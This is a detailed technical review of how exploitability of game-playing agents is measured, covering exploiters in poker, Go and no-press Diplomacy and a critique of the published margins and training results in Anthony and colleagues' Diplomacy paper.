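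The researchers first tested the method on cases where they knew the right answer. In seven small games, against policies that roughly approximated an equilibrium, it recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact total gain. Against a player who acts at random in limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, it found 7,960 mbb/h of a possible 8,800, summed over both seats, compared with 5,690 for LBR.

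Against Slumbot, the comparison looks quite different:

| Exploiter | Bets it could make | Rounds in which it could bet | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBR | None: fold or call only | None | 522 |
| LBR | 56 sizes | All four | 763 |
| ISMCTS-BR | Pot-sized or all-in | All four | 1,259 |
| LBR | 56 sizes | Last two | 3,763 |
| LBR | Pot-sized or all-in | Last two | 4,020 |

ISMCTS-BR won more than every version of LBR that did not have to wait, but less than a third as much as the best version that did. The comparison is imperfect because Timbers and colleagues had to use a reconstruction of the 2016 program, but the difference is large. A simple rule from someone who knew poker won far more than a general method that ran on about 130 specialised AI chips. ISMCTS-BR could in principle have learned to wait during training, but evidently it did not learn to do so well enough.

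Timbers and colleagues also trained an exploiter to beat two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, at Go. When trained directly against the full-strength versions, the exploiter won roughly 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. The researchers then tried a curriculum in which AlphaZero started with only one search simulation per move and increased in stages to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and the full 800. The exploiter's win rate rose to around 90%.

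### The result depends on the search budget

The curriculum improved the search for the AlphaZero agents' weaknesses, but the agents stayed the same. The strength of the strongest exploiter found therefore depends not only on the agent but also on the search method, the computing power, the researchers' knowledge of the game and the number of things they tried.

Comparisons between two agents therefore need care, even when both margins are high. Using the same computing power against each agent is a sensible minimum, but the comparison is still unfair if the search method suits one agent better, as with the borrowed value function in Diplomacy.

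Researchers can check the search by enlarging the exploiter and seeing whether it does better. In the Diplomacy study, the strongest exploiters' margins against the final networks were still growing when the number of base profiles rose from two to four, the most that Anthony and colleagues reported. More profiles would probably have increased the margins further, so the 34-point margin seems to reflect where the search stopped. A margin that stops growing is more reassuring, but it may only mean that this type of exploiter has reached its limit. SBR, for example, would still look just one turn ahead even with unlimited profiles. It is therefore worth trying exploiters that work in different ways and reporting the highest score.

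An exploiter's progress during training can also be informative. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters in Leduc poker against a player who always folds and against a rough approximation of an equilibrium. The two policies have almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the second was harder to exploit. Publishing the exploiter's learning curve makes this difference visible, which reporting only the final figure does not.

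Training should also start from several random seeds, because one run may get stuck where another succeeds. When Rudolph and colleagues trained agents to play Dark Hex, one algorithm with some settings found an exact equilibrium on only some seeds.

*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) maintains an ensemble of possible best responses for each player and uses whichever currently scores highest. Training only that one caused problems in some games because the others didn't improve, so the method trains every member of the ensemble, with more weight on the better ones. It is designed to find equilibria, but someone testing a fixed agent could train a group of exploiters in the same way.

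Choosing the exploiter with the best test results tends to overstate its strength. If ten exploiters would each win 20% of games in the long run, and a researcher tests each one over 1,000 games, the best of the ten will typically appear about two percentage points stronger than it is, by luck. Testing the winner again in new games corrects this bias. Rudolph and colleagues took a similar precaution when comparing training algorithms. They tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, chose the best five, and ran those again with ten new seeds.

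Finally, researchers can test an exploiter in games where exact answers exist, as Timbers and colleagues did. An exploiter that misses half the available gain there should not be trusted much elsewhere. Success is harder to interpret. Rudolph and colleagues argue that tiny games such as Leduc poker reward great precision in a few recurring situations, while large games require good play in situations the agent has never met. Their five larger games are a better test of such play, but all have two players. Blotto provides exact answers for up to five players, but it lasts only one turn, so it cannot test the value function that SBR relies on in Diplomacy.

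## What is few-shot exploitability, and how does it differ from learning from a few games?

Few-shot exploitability is the margin of an SBR exploiter that gets one, two or four samples of its opponents' orders before each move and otherwise uses networks independent of the agent it attacks. Anthony and colleagues proposed the measure because people can exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. A program that is hard to exploit quickly may be closer to human level, even if a more thorough search would find large weaknesses in it.

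### An exploiter with neutral parts

The few-shot exploiter chooses its moves in the same way as the strongest exploiter but gets its parts from different places:

| Part | Strongest exploiter | Few-shot exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Base profiles | Tested policy | Tested policy |
| Number of profiles | 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Candidate actions | Tested policy and imitation network | Imitation network |
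| Value function | Tested policy's own | A separate training run's |

The two differ in that the few-shot exploiter takes only the profiles from the tested agent. Despite the name, the number of profiles does not distinguish them.

This makes scores easier to compare, because the exploiter draws candidates from the same network and evaluates positions with the same value function in every test. With the strongest exploiter, two agents' margins may differ because the agents supply different networks or value functions.

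The imitation network is a reasonable neutral source of candidate moves, because it produces moves that people often play and every training run began from it. Its value function was too weak to use, so Anthony and colleagues took one from an independent reinforcement-learning run and used it against every agent, including the imitation network.

The exploiter's neutral parts can still work better against some agents than others. The borrowed value network learned from games between the agents of its own run, so it probably predicts best against agents that play similarly. The few-shot exploiter is also unlikely to consider candidate orders that people almost never give, even when only those orders would exploit an agent's weakness. An agent that drifts away from human play during training could therefore seem to become less exploitable simply because human-like replies no longer take advantage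 of its mistakes.

Part of the exploiter's score also does not depend on the profiles, because a program that compares a few hundred candidate moves using a good value network will beat many weak opponents even if it predicts them badly. A useful control would run the same exploiter with base profiles from the imitation network instead of from the tested policy. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the exploiter gained from seeing the agent's own play.

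### A shot is a sample of orders, not a finished game

A few-shot exploiter begins every SBR decision by drawing fresh base profiles, which it uses to choose one set of orders and then discards. It keeps nothing from earlier turns or games, so its play against an agent doesn't change with experience. This differs from the usual meaning of "few-shot" in machine learning, which describes a system that learns a task from a handful of examples. A few-shot exploiter doesn't watch a few games to learn the agent's habits.

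The number of shots is therefore per turn, and the total over a game is much larger. Diplomacy has two movement turns per year, one in spring and one in autumn. In a 20-year game, an exploiter that sees one profile per turn sees 40 profiles for those turns alone, and one that sees four per turn sees 160. Each profile contains orders for all six opponents.

The profiles are also far more useful than the same number of orders from old games. For example, suppose the French unit in Marseilles supports the attack on Burgundy 90% of the time. An Italian player who has finished three games against this agent may never have met the position, and would then have to guess from similar ones. The few-shot exploiter samples orders from the policy in this exact position, just before choosing its own. A single profile would reveal all six opponents' orders if the agent always gave the same orders there,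 but if the agent mixes its orders, the profile is only one possibility and may mislead the exploiter.

This kind of access requires a copy of the policy that the exploiter can query throughout the game, which no human opponent has. With this access, the exploiter doesn't have to generalise from positions it has already seen to new ones, which is the hardest part of learning from a few games.

In other ways the few-shot exploiter is much more limited than a person. It looks only one turn ahead and has no memory of its own, so it cannot detect that an agent always neglects the same border, test how the agent reacts to a move, or repeat a tactic that won the previous game.

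The imitation network's habit of ordering all its units to hold shows the difference. Anthony and colleagues suspect that the network reproduced this habit so readily because its input included the previous turn's orders. If so, one turn of holding makes another more likely. A person who noticed this could look for ways to trigger the holding and then take undefended supply centres for several turns. The few-shot exploiter can take advantage once a profile shows the units holding, but it cannot plan to cause the holding.

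The measure can therefore understate or overstate how easily people can exploit an agent. An agent with a low few-shot margin might still lose repeatedly to someone who has found one reliable trick. People might also find an agent with a high margin hard to predict, because they cannot sample its orders. Anthony and colleagues say only that the measure may track progress towards human level, and they did not test it with human exploiters.

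### Two experts against six copies

Gray and colleagues ran the closest test with people. They invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses in three programs. In each game, one of the two played against six copies of the same program. They played 35 games in total against each program, five as each country.

The programs were DipNet, an improved imitation agent and SearchBot. The improved agent learned only from players with above-average ratings and had a better network design. SearchBot adds a search for an approximate equilibrium to that agent. An equal share is 14.3%. The last column below gives a worst-case standard error, calculated from the average score and the number of games on the assumption that the games were independent:

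| Program | Experts' average score | Standard error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | 8.2 points |
| Improved imitation agent | 22.5% | 7.1 points |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | 3.9 points |

The 33-point fall from DipNet to SearchBot is more than three and a half times its worst-case standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The fall from DipNet to the improved imitation agent is only about one and a half times its own. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They credit search with the largest improvement, although the two steps are almost the same size in percentage points (16.6 and 16.8).

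With each country, the experts always played all their games against DipNet first, then those against the improved imitation agent, and finally those against SearchBot. If they improved with practice, the order helped them against SearchBot, and their low score is stronger evidence of its strength. The score is weaker evidence if they got tired or lost interest. Playing the programs in random order would have separated these effects from the programs' strength.

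The experts learned from finished games and could use memory and long plans, but they could not see the programs' probabilities. In that sense, the trial comes much closer than the few-shot measure to testing what happens after a few games. But an average over all 35 games does not show how quickly the experts learned. Measuring that would require comparing their first game with a country to their fifth, and five games per country is very few for such a comparison.

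The trial also tested only two people, and their best-known results came in the version of Diplomacy with negotiation. Other players might be better at reading opponents who send no messages.

The two experts scored 5.7% against SearchBot, but a best responder might do far better, so their score doesn't show that SearchBot is unexploitable. The experts scored 22.5% against the improved imitation agent, for example, but an exploiter that Gray and colleagues trained against it by reinforcement learning scored at least 54%.

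### Exploiting an opponent from its past play

Three papers from 2026 study exploiters that must learn from an opponent's earlier play. All three use two-player games, mostly the small poker games Kuhn and Leduc. An exploiter in these games could safely play an equilibrium policy, but if it departs from that policy, a strong opponent can exploit it. Researchers therefore have to consider both how much the exploiter wins and how exploitable it becomes.

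AlphaExploitem, the poker agent in Murgoci, Spaan and Oren's 2026 paper of the same name, reads a record of every hand it has completed against its current opponent. One part of its network condenses each past hand into a list of numbers, and another looks for patterns across hands. Separate parts process the cards and bets of the hand in progress. The agent trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a broader collection of its past versions, and hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds.

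To measure what the record was worth, Murgoci and colleagues hid it from the finished agent and tested it again. These are its average winnings in big blinds per hand:

| Game and opponents | With past hands | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, opponents from training | +1.10 | +0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | +1.16 | +0.52 |
| Kuhn, opponents from training | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Kuhn, new opponents | +0.10 | +0.03 |

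Hiding the record of past hands could exaggerate its value, because the agent had learned to rely on it. But an agent that never had such a record, and trained only against strong versions of itself, won about +0.5 per hand against the training opponents in Leduc. So past hands seem to account for roughly half of the winnings there.

However, many of the test opponents were extreme, and almost all followed fixed policies. Among the new opponents in Kuhn poker, only one changed its policy, switching between wild betting and constant folding every 50 hands. An opponent that adjusts to being exploited would be a harder test.

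AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player. This does not show that the agent is hard to exploit, since a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. To measure how exploitable AlphaExploitem becomes while it adapts, researchers would have to calculate or train a best response to it.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, tried to build caution into the training. Their agent first plays an equilibrium policy in Leduc while it learns to predict what different opponents will do. In a second phase it learns to imitate a blend of the equilibrium policy and the best response to its current opponent. The weight on the equilibrium is

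λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. Against an opponent with ε = 0.20, the equilibrium gets a weight of 17.5% and the best response 82.5%. From ε = 0.40 upwards, the agent imitates only the best response. The formula applies only during training; when the agent meets a new opponent, it has to judge from the play so far how far to depart from equilibrium.

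Against 12 new opponents, the agent won on average 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium policy did with the same cards. About two-thirds of the total gain came from one very aggressive opponent, against whom the agent gained 0.821, and without that opponent the average gain falls to about 0.04. The agent did worse than the equilibrium policy against four of the 12, all among the less exploitable ones. Its largest shortfall was 0.171, against a player who called slightly too often. When an opponent makes only small mistakes, the agent can easily lose more by guessing wrong about them than it could gain by exploiting them.

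Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, put a hard limit on the risk. Their agent starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when the whole confidence interval for the opponent's frequency is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Suppose equilibrium players call 40% of the time in some situation, and the interval for this opponent runs from 58% to 82%. The agent then assumes 58%, the frequency in the interval closest to equilibrium.

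The agent next computes a restricted response by solving a version of the game in which the opponent follows this cautious model with weight p at each decision and plays freely with weight 1 − p. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Values in between produce policies that exploit the suspected mistakes but still guard against an opponent who does not make them. Before playing any new policy, the agent calculates the policy's exact exploitability and rejects the policy if it exceeds a set budget.

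Li and Huang tested this against 24 Leduc opponents for 800 hands each, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Over the last fifth of the hands, the cautious agent gained 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play. A simpler method gained 0.034. It plays the equilibrium until test bets prove profitable, then switches to a full best response to its model. Best responders that knew the opponents completely gained 1.169, so the cautious agent made about 18% of the maximum gain.

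The agent's exploitability depends heavily on how it hedges. Another version used the same model but played a full best response to it in half the hands and the equilibrium in the rest. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget. A best response to an almost sound opponent can be an extreme policy, and playing it half the time leaves half of its exposure. The restricted response accounts for the free opponent when it chooses each action, and its exploitability never exceeded 0.15.

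The budget also protects the agent from deception. One test opponent pretended to have a serious weakness, then switched to a best response once the agent tried to exploit it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand on average, compared with 1.25 for a version without the budget. If the agent's model of its opponent is wrong, the agent can still miss winnings, but its expected loss cannot exceed the limit.

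This method cannot currently provide the same protection in Diplomacy, because the best response used in the check cannot be computed and the game has no guaranteed score for the budget to protect.

Learning from past play can take many observations, as the Leduc results also show. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about 1,000 observations of the relevant situations to confirm a shift from 10% to 28% in how often an opponent takes an action. In 800 hands, the Leduc agent sees only tens in each group. Among 12 opponents whose small mistakes were spread over many decisions, it found enough evidence to act against one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. AlphaExploitem and StratFormer can respond sooner because they met many kinds of weak player in training. The few-shot exploiter in Diplomacy needs neither long observation nor prior experience of the agent's habits, because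 it can sample the agent's orders directly in every position it reaches.

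## Did training make the Diplomacy agents less exploitable?

Training made the Diplomacy agents less exploitable by few-shot exploiters, but not clearly less exploitable by the strongest exploiters that Anthony and colleagues could find. They report that all their agents were still fairly exploitable after training. The strongest exploiters scored 48% against six copies of an agent, and this strongest exploit "does not change much through training". They also found the agents more exploitable at low softmax temperatures, which they take as a sign that the agents mix their strategies usefully.

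The evidence about training comes from only four networks: the imitation network that training started from, and one final network from each of three training methods.

### The training loop

The imitation network had learned from about 116,000 human games. Players could negotiate in most of these games, but the network's training drew equally on games with and without negotiation. The network proposes orders and also predicts each player's final score. Starting from this network, every training run repeated four steps:

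1. Apply SBR to saved networks. The resulting policy, called the training target, chooses orders for all seven countries.
2. Let the training target play games against itself, and record the positions, orders and results.
3. Train the next policy network to predict the orders that SBR chose, and the next value network to predict the results.
4. Save the new networks and return to step 1.

SBR usually plays better than the network it uses because it compares several sets of orders before choosing one. The next network learns to make similar choices without search, and SBR can then improve on those choices.

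The search during training is small. On each turn, SBR draws two base profiles, which all seven countries share, and 16 candidates for each country, so it evaluates 2 × 16 × 7 = 224 positions. In the main runs, half the candidates came from the imitation network, so human-like orders remained among the candidates throughout training.

When a reviewer asked what guarantees that such a small search finds a good response, Anthony and colleagues replied that SBR has no such guarantee. For B profiles, there is a game with at most 2(B + 2) actions in which SBR favors an inferior action, so with two profiles this can happen in a game with only eight actions. They then tried other settings in Diplomacy, with 4 or 8 candidates instead of 16, or one or four profiles instead of two. The final networks averaged between 18% and 23% against six copies of DipNet in every setting, so the agents' strength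 did not depend much on these choices. The researchers did not report exploitability for these runs.

Training games also end differently from test games. In training, each year after the first two carries a 5% chance of a forced draw, in which the players share the point in proportion to their supply centres. Test games can last about 80 years, and the survivors share the point equally. The value networks therefore learned to predict a slightly different score from the test score. The strongest exploiters rely on those networks, so this may have lowered their scores.

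### What each training method responds to

The three methods differ in which opponents SBR responds to and which responses the next network learns:

| Method | SBR responds to | The next network learns |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | The latest network | The newest response |
| FPPI-1 | The latest network, which approximates the average of past responses | All responses so far, equally weighted |
| FPPI-2 | A past network chosen at random | The newest response |

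Iterated best response (IBR) can cycle through the same policies when each best response is exact. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock would switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each of these policies loses every game to the next.

FPPI stands for fictitious play policy iteration. In fictitious play, each player responds to the whole history of the opponents' choices. In rock-paper-scissors, if the history starts with rock, the best response is paper until paper makes up two-thirds of the history. Then scissors becomes the best response, and later rock. The best response changes less often as the history grows, and each move's share of the history approaches a third. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the responses converges to a Nash equilibrium.

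FPPI-1 trains a single network to represent this average. Before each training game, it picks a past iteration at random, and SBR recreates that iteration's response using the networks saved at the time. The new network learns from all these games, so it keeps learning from old responses even when newer ones are much better. It also loses the correlations between the players' choices.

FPPI-2 trains each new network only on the newest response and averages past strategies outside the network. For each base profile, it picks a past network at random and uses it for all the opponents, which preserves the connections between their strategies. SBR can still take its candidate moves and value function from the latest networks, even when the opponents are old.

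As a result, the final FPPI-2 network is not the policy that fictitious play is supposed to bring close to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the history might contain a third of each move while the newest response is always scissors. SBR's random sampling makes the real networks less extreme than this, but the final network can still differ from the mixture of all past networks. Anthony and colleagues measured the exploitability of the final FPPI-2 network alone. They did not report a figure for the mixture, which might be less exploitable.

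All three methods produced much stronger players. A single trained network scored between 24% and 29% against six copies of the imitation network, depending on the method. With the roles reversed, the imitation network scored between 2% and 4%. These scores are averages over five training runs per method.

### Margins before and after training

The 2020 conference version of the paper gives these margins for exploiters that draw one, two or four base profiles:

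| Tested network | Few-shot: 1 | Few-shot: 2 | Few-shot: 4 | Best found: 1 | Best found: 2 | Best found: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.170 | 0.216 | 0.261 | 0.170 | 0.216 | 0.261 |
| IBR | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.185 | 0.156 | 0.250 | 0.325 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.057 | 0.130 | 0.182 | 0.129 | 0.201 | 0.275 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.043 | 0.115 | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.218 | 0.266 |

Each figure has a stated uncertainty of about 0.01. Anthony and colleagues call the figures exploitability but don't give a formula for calculating them from an exploiter's average score. It is fairly safe to infer that each figure is the average score minus 1/7, because they define exploitability as a margin and the same tables include a small negative value for one training target. An average score can't be negative.

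On this reading, every trained network had a lower few-shot margin than the imitation network. The margin was 66% to 75% lower with one profile, 40% to 47% lower with two, and 29% to 36% lower with four. Each extra profile helped the exploiter more against the trained networks than against the imitation network. The data do not show how much of the trained networks' advantage would remain at 16 or 64 profiles.

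With one profile, the best exploits found had somewhat lower margins after training. With four, the margins were higher for all three methods. The increase was only 0.005 for FPPI-2, well within the uncertainty, but 0.064 for IBR, about a quarter of the starting value. "Does not change much" is a reasonable description of FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 at four profiles, but less so of IBR.

According to the captions, each network was tested at the temperature with the highest lower bound on exploitability. Since a network plays a different policy at each temperature, 0.325 is a lower bound only for the IBR policy at one unnamed temperature. The discussion of the graphs describes all four networks as least exploitable at t = 0.5, so if the captions are right, the tables should show them at some other temperature.

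The rule also implies that, if the tables give each network's highest margin at any temperature, no exploiter in the graphs should score more than 0.325 + 0.143 = 46.8% against a final network. The main text gives 48%. The difference of about one percentage point is roughly the size of the uncertainty, but the 48% does not come straight from the table.

### What "through training" means here

In their appendix on exploitability, Anthony and colleagues compare only the imitation network with the final networks, although the phrase "through training" suggests that they followed exploitability from one iteration to the next. The graphs have temperature on the horizontal axis, and none shows exploitability at intermediate checkpoints (networks saved during training).

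Comparing only the start and end of training cannot show when the few-shot margin fell. Most of the improvement may have come in the first iteration or two, when SBR could correct the imitation network's simplest mistakes. The margin might also have reached its lowest point halfway through and then risen. The strongest exploit could have changed considerably during training and returned to roughly its original level.

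The researchers did use intermediate checkpoints in other tests, where networks from the same run played each other. Nearly every later checkpoint did well as the single player against six copies of any earlier one. These scores give some lower bounds on the early networks' exploitability. If a later checkpoint scores 25% against an earlier one, the earlier one's margin is at least 0.107. But the scores are little help in judging whether exploitability fell, because the last network has no later network to play against it.

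The exploitability tests also cover only one training run per method, whereas the winrates above average over five. As in the paper's other tables of 1v6 scores, the stated uncertainty seems to reflect luck in the test games, not differences between training runs. FPPI-2's few-shot margin of 0.167 at four profiles is slightly lower than IBR's 0.185, but another pair of runs could easily reverse the order. The drop from 0.261 is more convincing because it appeared with all three methods.

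### The preprint gives different margins

A preprint of the same paper, whose latest revision dates from January 2022, reports another set of results for the final networks:

| Tested network | Few-shot: 1 | Few-shot: 2 | Few-shot: 4 | Best found: 1 | Best found: 2 | Best found: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.251 | 0.341 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.107 | 0.189 | 0.262 | 0.177 | 0.319 | 0.364 |
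| FPPI-2 | 0.021 | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.223 | 0.338 | 0.411 |

IBR's best-found margins are almost the same in the preprint and the conference version, but FPPI-2's differ greatly. At four profiles, FPPI-2's margin is 0.411 in the preprint and 0.266 in the conference version, a gap several times larger than the stated uncertainties can explain. That margin is the highest in the preprint but the lowest of the trained networks in the conference version.

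The few-shot results for FPPI-1 also differ between the conference version and the preprint. In the conference version, FPPI-1 improves on the imitation network about as much as the other methods do. In the preprint, its margin at four profiles is 0.262, almost the same as the imitation network's 0.261 in the conference version. This comparison mixes the two versions because the preprint's tables have no row for the imitation network.

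Both versions nevertheless contain the same sentence about a 48% winrate. The preprint's table contradicts that figure, since its margin of 0.411 corresponds to a winrate of about 55%. Both versions also list only IBR and FPPI-2 as less exploitable than the imitation network in the few-shot tests. This matches the preprint's figures but omits FPPI-1's improvement in the conference version.

Neither version explains why the margins differ. The preprint is dated later, but its figures are probably older. One reviewer in 2020 asked why IBR and FPPI-2 scored only 12.9% and 12.7% in games against networks from the same method. Those figures appear in the preprint, while the conference version has 13.6% and 13.5%. In the preprint, Anthony and colleagues also promise to release the agents if the paper is accepted, and several additions they promised the reviewers are missing.

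The conference figures are therefore the better ones to use, but the disagreement between the two versions limits the conclusions they can support. In both versions, the strongest exploiters do better than the few-shot exploiters against every trained network. The versions differ on which training method produced the least exploitable agent and on how large the best-found margins are. They also differ on results other than exploitability. The trained networks averaged 19% to 26% against six copies of DipNet in the preprint and 20% to 30% in the conference version.

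### Was the imitation network less exploitable to begin with?

A reviewer of Anthony and colleagues' paper suspected that training had made the agents more exploitable. The reviewer was concerned that good results against DipNet might not show general strength. Training starts by computing a response to a network that learned from the same human games as DipNet, so a trained agent might beat DipNet only as paper beats rock. The reviewer suggested exploitability as one possible check, but read the appendix as showing that the imitation network might be less exploitable than the trained ones.

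To address the concern about strength, Anthony and colleagues ran a new experiment testing FPPI-2 against Albert, a program that follows hand-written rules and did not learn from the human games. In the final version of the experiment, FPPI-2 averaged 68.7% against six copies of Albert, compared with 42.0% for DipNet. The reviewer found this convincing evidence that FPPI-2 was stronger.

They answered the question about exploitability by saying that the imitation network's exploiter had to use a borrowed value function and might have been worse than the other exploiters. They added that they had since tried other value functions and could now exploit the imitation network more than they could exploit the trained agents.

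The table in the conference version does not support this last statement. The imitation network has the highest best-found margin with one profile but the lowest with four. The paper acknowledges that the exploiters for the trained networks were much better tuned to their opponents.

The imitation network's results also look odd, because its best-found margins match its few-shot margins to three decimal places for all three numbers of profiles, and the stated uncertainties match as well. According to the text, the stronger exploiter differed from the few-shot one by adding candidates from a trained network to those from the imitation network. Two separate sets of games would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, so the table probably gives the same results twice and may not contain any result for an exploiter designed specifically for the imitation network.

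The claim that exploitability "does not change much" therefore rests on an unreliable baseline. If a better exploiter could beat the imitation network by 0.35, training made all three final networks less exploitable. If 0.261 is already close to the largest possible margin against the imitation network, training left FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 about as exploitable as before and made IBR more exploitable.

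The reviewer suggested testing this by training one reinforcement-learning agent against six fixed copies of FPPI-2 and another against six fixed copies of the imitation network. Neither exploiter would need its opponent's value function. The reviewer expected these exploiters to find better responses and make the results easier to compare. The conference version does not include such a test, though Gray and colleagues trained an exploiter of this kind against their own imitation agent.

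The meta-reviewer of Anthony and colleagues' paper judged that the rebuttal only partly addressed concerns about whether the comparison with earlier agents was fair. The meta-reviewer recommended clarifying in the final version that training starts with what is effectively a response to DipNet.

### How few-shot margins can fall while the strongest exploit stays the same

The two exploiters differ only in their candidates and value functions. With four profiles, replacing the neutral candidates and value function with tailored ones raised the margin against the final IBR network from 0.185 to 0.325, a gain of 0.140. The gain was 0.093 for FPPI-1 and 0.099 for FPPI-2.

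Part of the fall in few-shot exploitability probably reflects general improvement in play, since a weak agent loses to almost any good opponent, even one that cannot predict its orders. Ordinary FPPI-2 networks, which do not sample their opponents' orders, averaged 24.7% against six copies of the imitation network and 13.5% against six copies of FPPI-2 from another run. Their margin fell by 0.112, from 0.104 to just below zero. The margin of the few-shot exploiter, which does sample the tested agent's orders, fell by a similar amount, between 0.094 and 0.127. The comparison is rough, because the tests may have used different temperatures and the ordinary networks' scores are averages over several runs.

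The imitation network had a habit of ordering all its units to hold, a mistake that training might have removed. An exploiter needs no special knowledge to take undefended supply centres, and the necessary moves are common in human play. Anthony and colleagues note that SBR easily corrects this habit. Training could have removed weaknesses that any competent opponent would punish, while leaving others that can be exploited only by understanding these particular agents well and predicting their play accurately. In their main table, no ordinary opponent averaged more than 13.5% against six FPPI-2 networks, while the best exploiter found scored about 41% against the FPPI-2 network they tested.

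But the neutral exploiter may also have become less suitable, because its candidates were human-like and the trained agents played differently from people. The trained agents supported other countries' moves much more often than the imitation network did, and supported other countries' holds much less often. Neighbouring countries were also less likely to leave each other alone.

The agents' drift from human play was limited because half of the candidates during training came from the imitation network. Runs that took all their candidates from the latest network seem to have drifted further. Their agents averaged 13% to 14% against six copies of DipNet, compared with 19% to 24% for similar runs that included the imitation network's candidates. Measuring the few-shot exploitability of the agents trained without those candidates would help show how much the result depends on human-like play,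 but the published tests don't include them.

An invented example shows why the two margins alone cannot settle whether true exploitability fell. Suppose a perfect best responder would gain 0.50 against the imitation network. The few-shot and best-found exploiters each find 52% of that, for a margin of 0.26. Two quite different histories then lead to almost the same measurements at the end of training:

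| | True exploitability after training | Share found by few-shot exploiter | Few-shot margin | Share found by best exploiter | Best-found margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training helped | 0.35 | 50% | 0.175 | 77% | 0.27 |
| Training did not help | 0.50 | 35% | 0.175 | 54% | 0.27 |

In the first case, the agent became less exploitable, but the best exploiter improved along with it because it used the agent's own networks. In the second case, the agent remained just as exploitable, but the few-shot exploiter found fewer of its weaknesses. An exploiter trained separately against each network, as the reviewer suggested, could help tell these cases apart if it found most of the available gain, because it would score much higher against the final network in the second case than in the first.

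## Do other exploiters and other games show the same trend?

In other games, exploitability sometimes falls with training and sometimes barely changes. In three-player Liar's Poker, exploiters win far less from a well-trained agent than from the same agent early in its training. In the fighting game Street Fighter, exploiters win about nine games in ten against every trained agent, almost as many as against the agent that training started from. Most other studies test only finished agents, so they reveal little about trends, but they show how much the result depends on the exploiter.

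### A learner against six frozen copies

The reviewer who doubted Anthony and colleagues' comparison wanted a separately trained exploiter for each network. Gray and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own Diplomacy programs in 2020. Their learner played against six fixed copies of a program and began as another copy, so it started with roughly an equal share of the points instead of losing every game.

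Training became unstable when the learner's choices grew too predictable. The usual remedy is a bonus for entropy, H = −E[log π(a)], which is higher when a policy spreads its probability over more actions. Diplomacy has too many possible sets of orders to compute this exactly. Summing the entropy of each unit's orders separately did not work well, probably because the orders depend on each other. Gray and colleagues estimated the effect of the bonus from sampled sets of orders, which they found critical for stable training.

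Averaged over six runs, the learner scored at least 54% against the imitation agent and at least 42% against a network trained to copy SearchBot. These scores are about 40 and 28 percentage points above an equal share.

The researchers used a copy because SearchBot is too slow for training a learner, which needs a very large number of games. Even at its fastest settings, SearchBot typically needs at least a minute per turn, so a 20-year game with 40 movement turns would take at least 40 minutes. To make the copy, they recorded SearchBot's games against itself and trained a network to predict its orders. The copy chooses its orders without search, but it is weaker than SearchBot.

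Gray and colleagues conclude that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its copy. This is plausible, since the copy probably makes mistakes that a search would avoid. But 42% is a lower bound only for the copy. Playing the finished exploiter against SearchBot would have given a bound for SearchBot too.

SearchBot's own search was tested on single turns, with each player limited to a sample of likely actions and everyone assumed to follow the imitation agent afterwards. In these tests, the imitation agent was only slightly less exploitable than a player choosing uniformly among 50 sampled actions. SearchBot's search reduced exploitability further the longer it ran. However, a program can do well on every one-turn problem and still be exploitable over a whole game, because the test assumes that nobody deviates on later turns.

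The copy of SearchBot learned to imitate a search that improved on an earlier network, as the networks in Anthony and colleagues' training loop did. The exploiter's score fell by 12 points after this one round, which suggests such training can reduce exploitability even when each network faces an exploiter trained specifically against it. However, this evidence comes from only one pair of networks, and SearchBot searches for an equilibrium, whereas SBR searches for a best response.

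BRBot, which looks one turn ahead, may have been a stronger exploiter than the learner. It had scored 69.3% against the same imitation agent, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the imitation agent played at temperature 0.1 against BRBot and at 0.5 against the learner.

These scores also can't be compared directly with the SBR margins from Anthony and colleagues, because the two papers score unfinished games differently. If a game runs out of time with the exploiter holding 16 supply centres and two surviving opponents holding 10 and 8, Gray and colleagues would give the exploiter 16² ÷ (16² + 10² + 8²), or 61% of the point. Anthony and colleagues would give it a third. The scoring also changes what an exploiter should aim for, since extra centres are worth having under Gray and colleagues' system even when the exploiter can't win. The tested networks and their temperatures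 differed as well.

### Two exploiters for one agent

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* gives a cleaner comparison, because it tests different exploiters against the same agent. The agent is a version of DORA trained for France vs Austria, a two-player variant of Diplomacy on the full map. It is superhuman. In 26 games against five leading players of the variant, including the top-ranked one, it averaged 78% after a correction for luck, where equal players would average 50%.

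One exploiter had only black-box access to DORA and learned by playing against it. It used the same kind of method as Gray and colleagues, but faster training allowed it to play the real searching agent instead of a copy. The exploiter won 77.0% of its games.

The other exploiter started with DORA's policy and value networks and continued DORA's training with one change. Normal training searches for an equilibrium between both players on each turn. The exploiter instead computed the tested agent's action probabilities for the turn, held them fixed, searched only for its own best reply, and trained its networks on these replies. It won 90.5% of its games.

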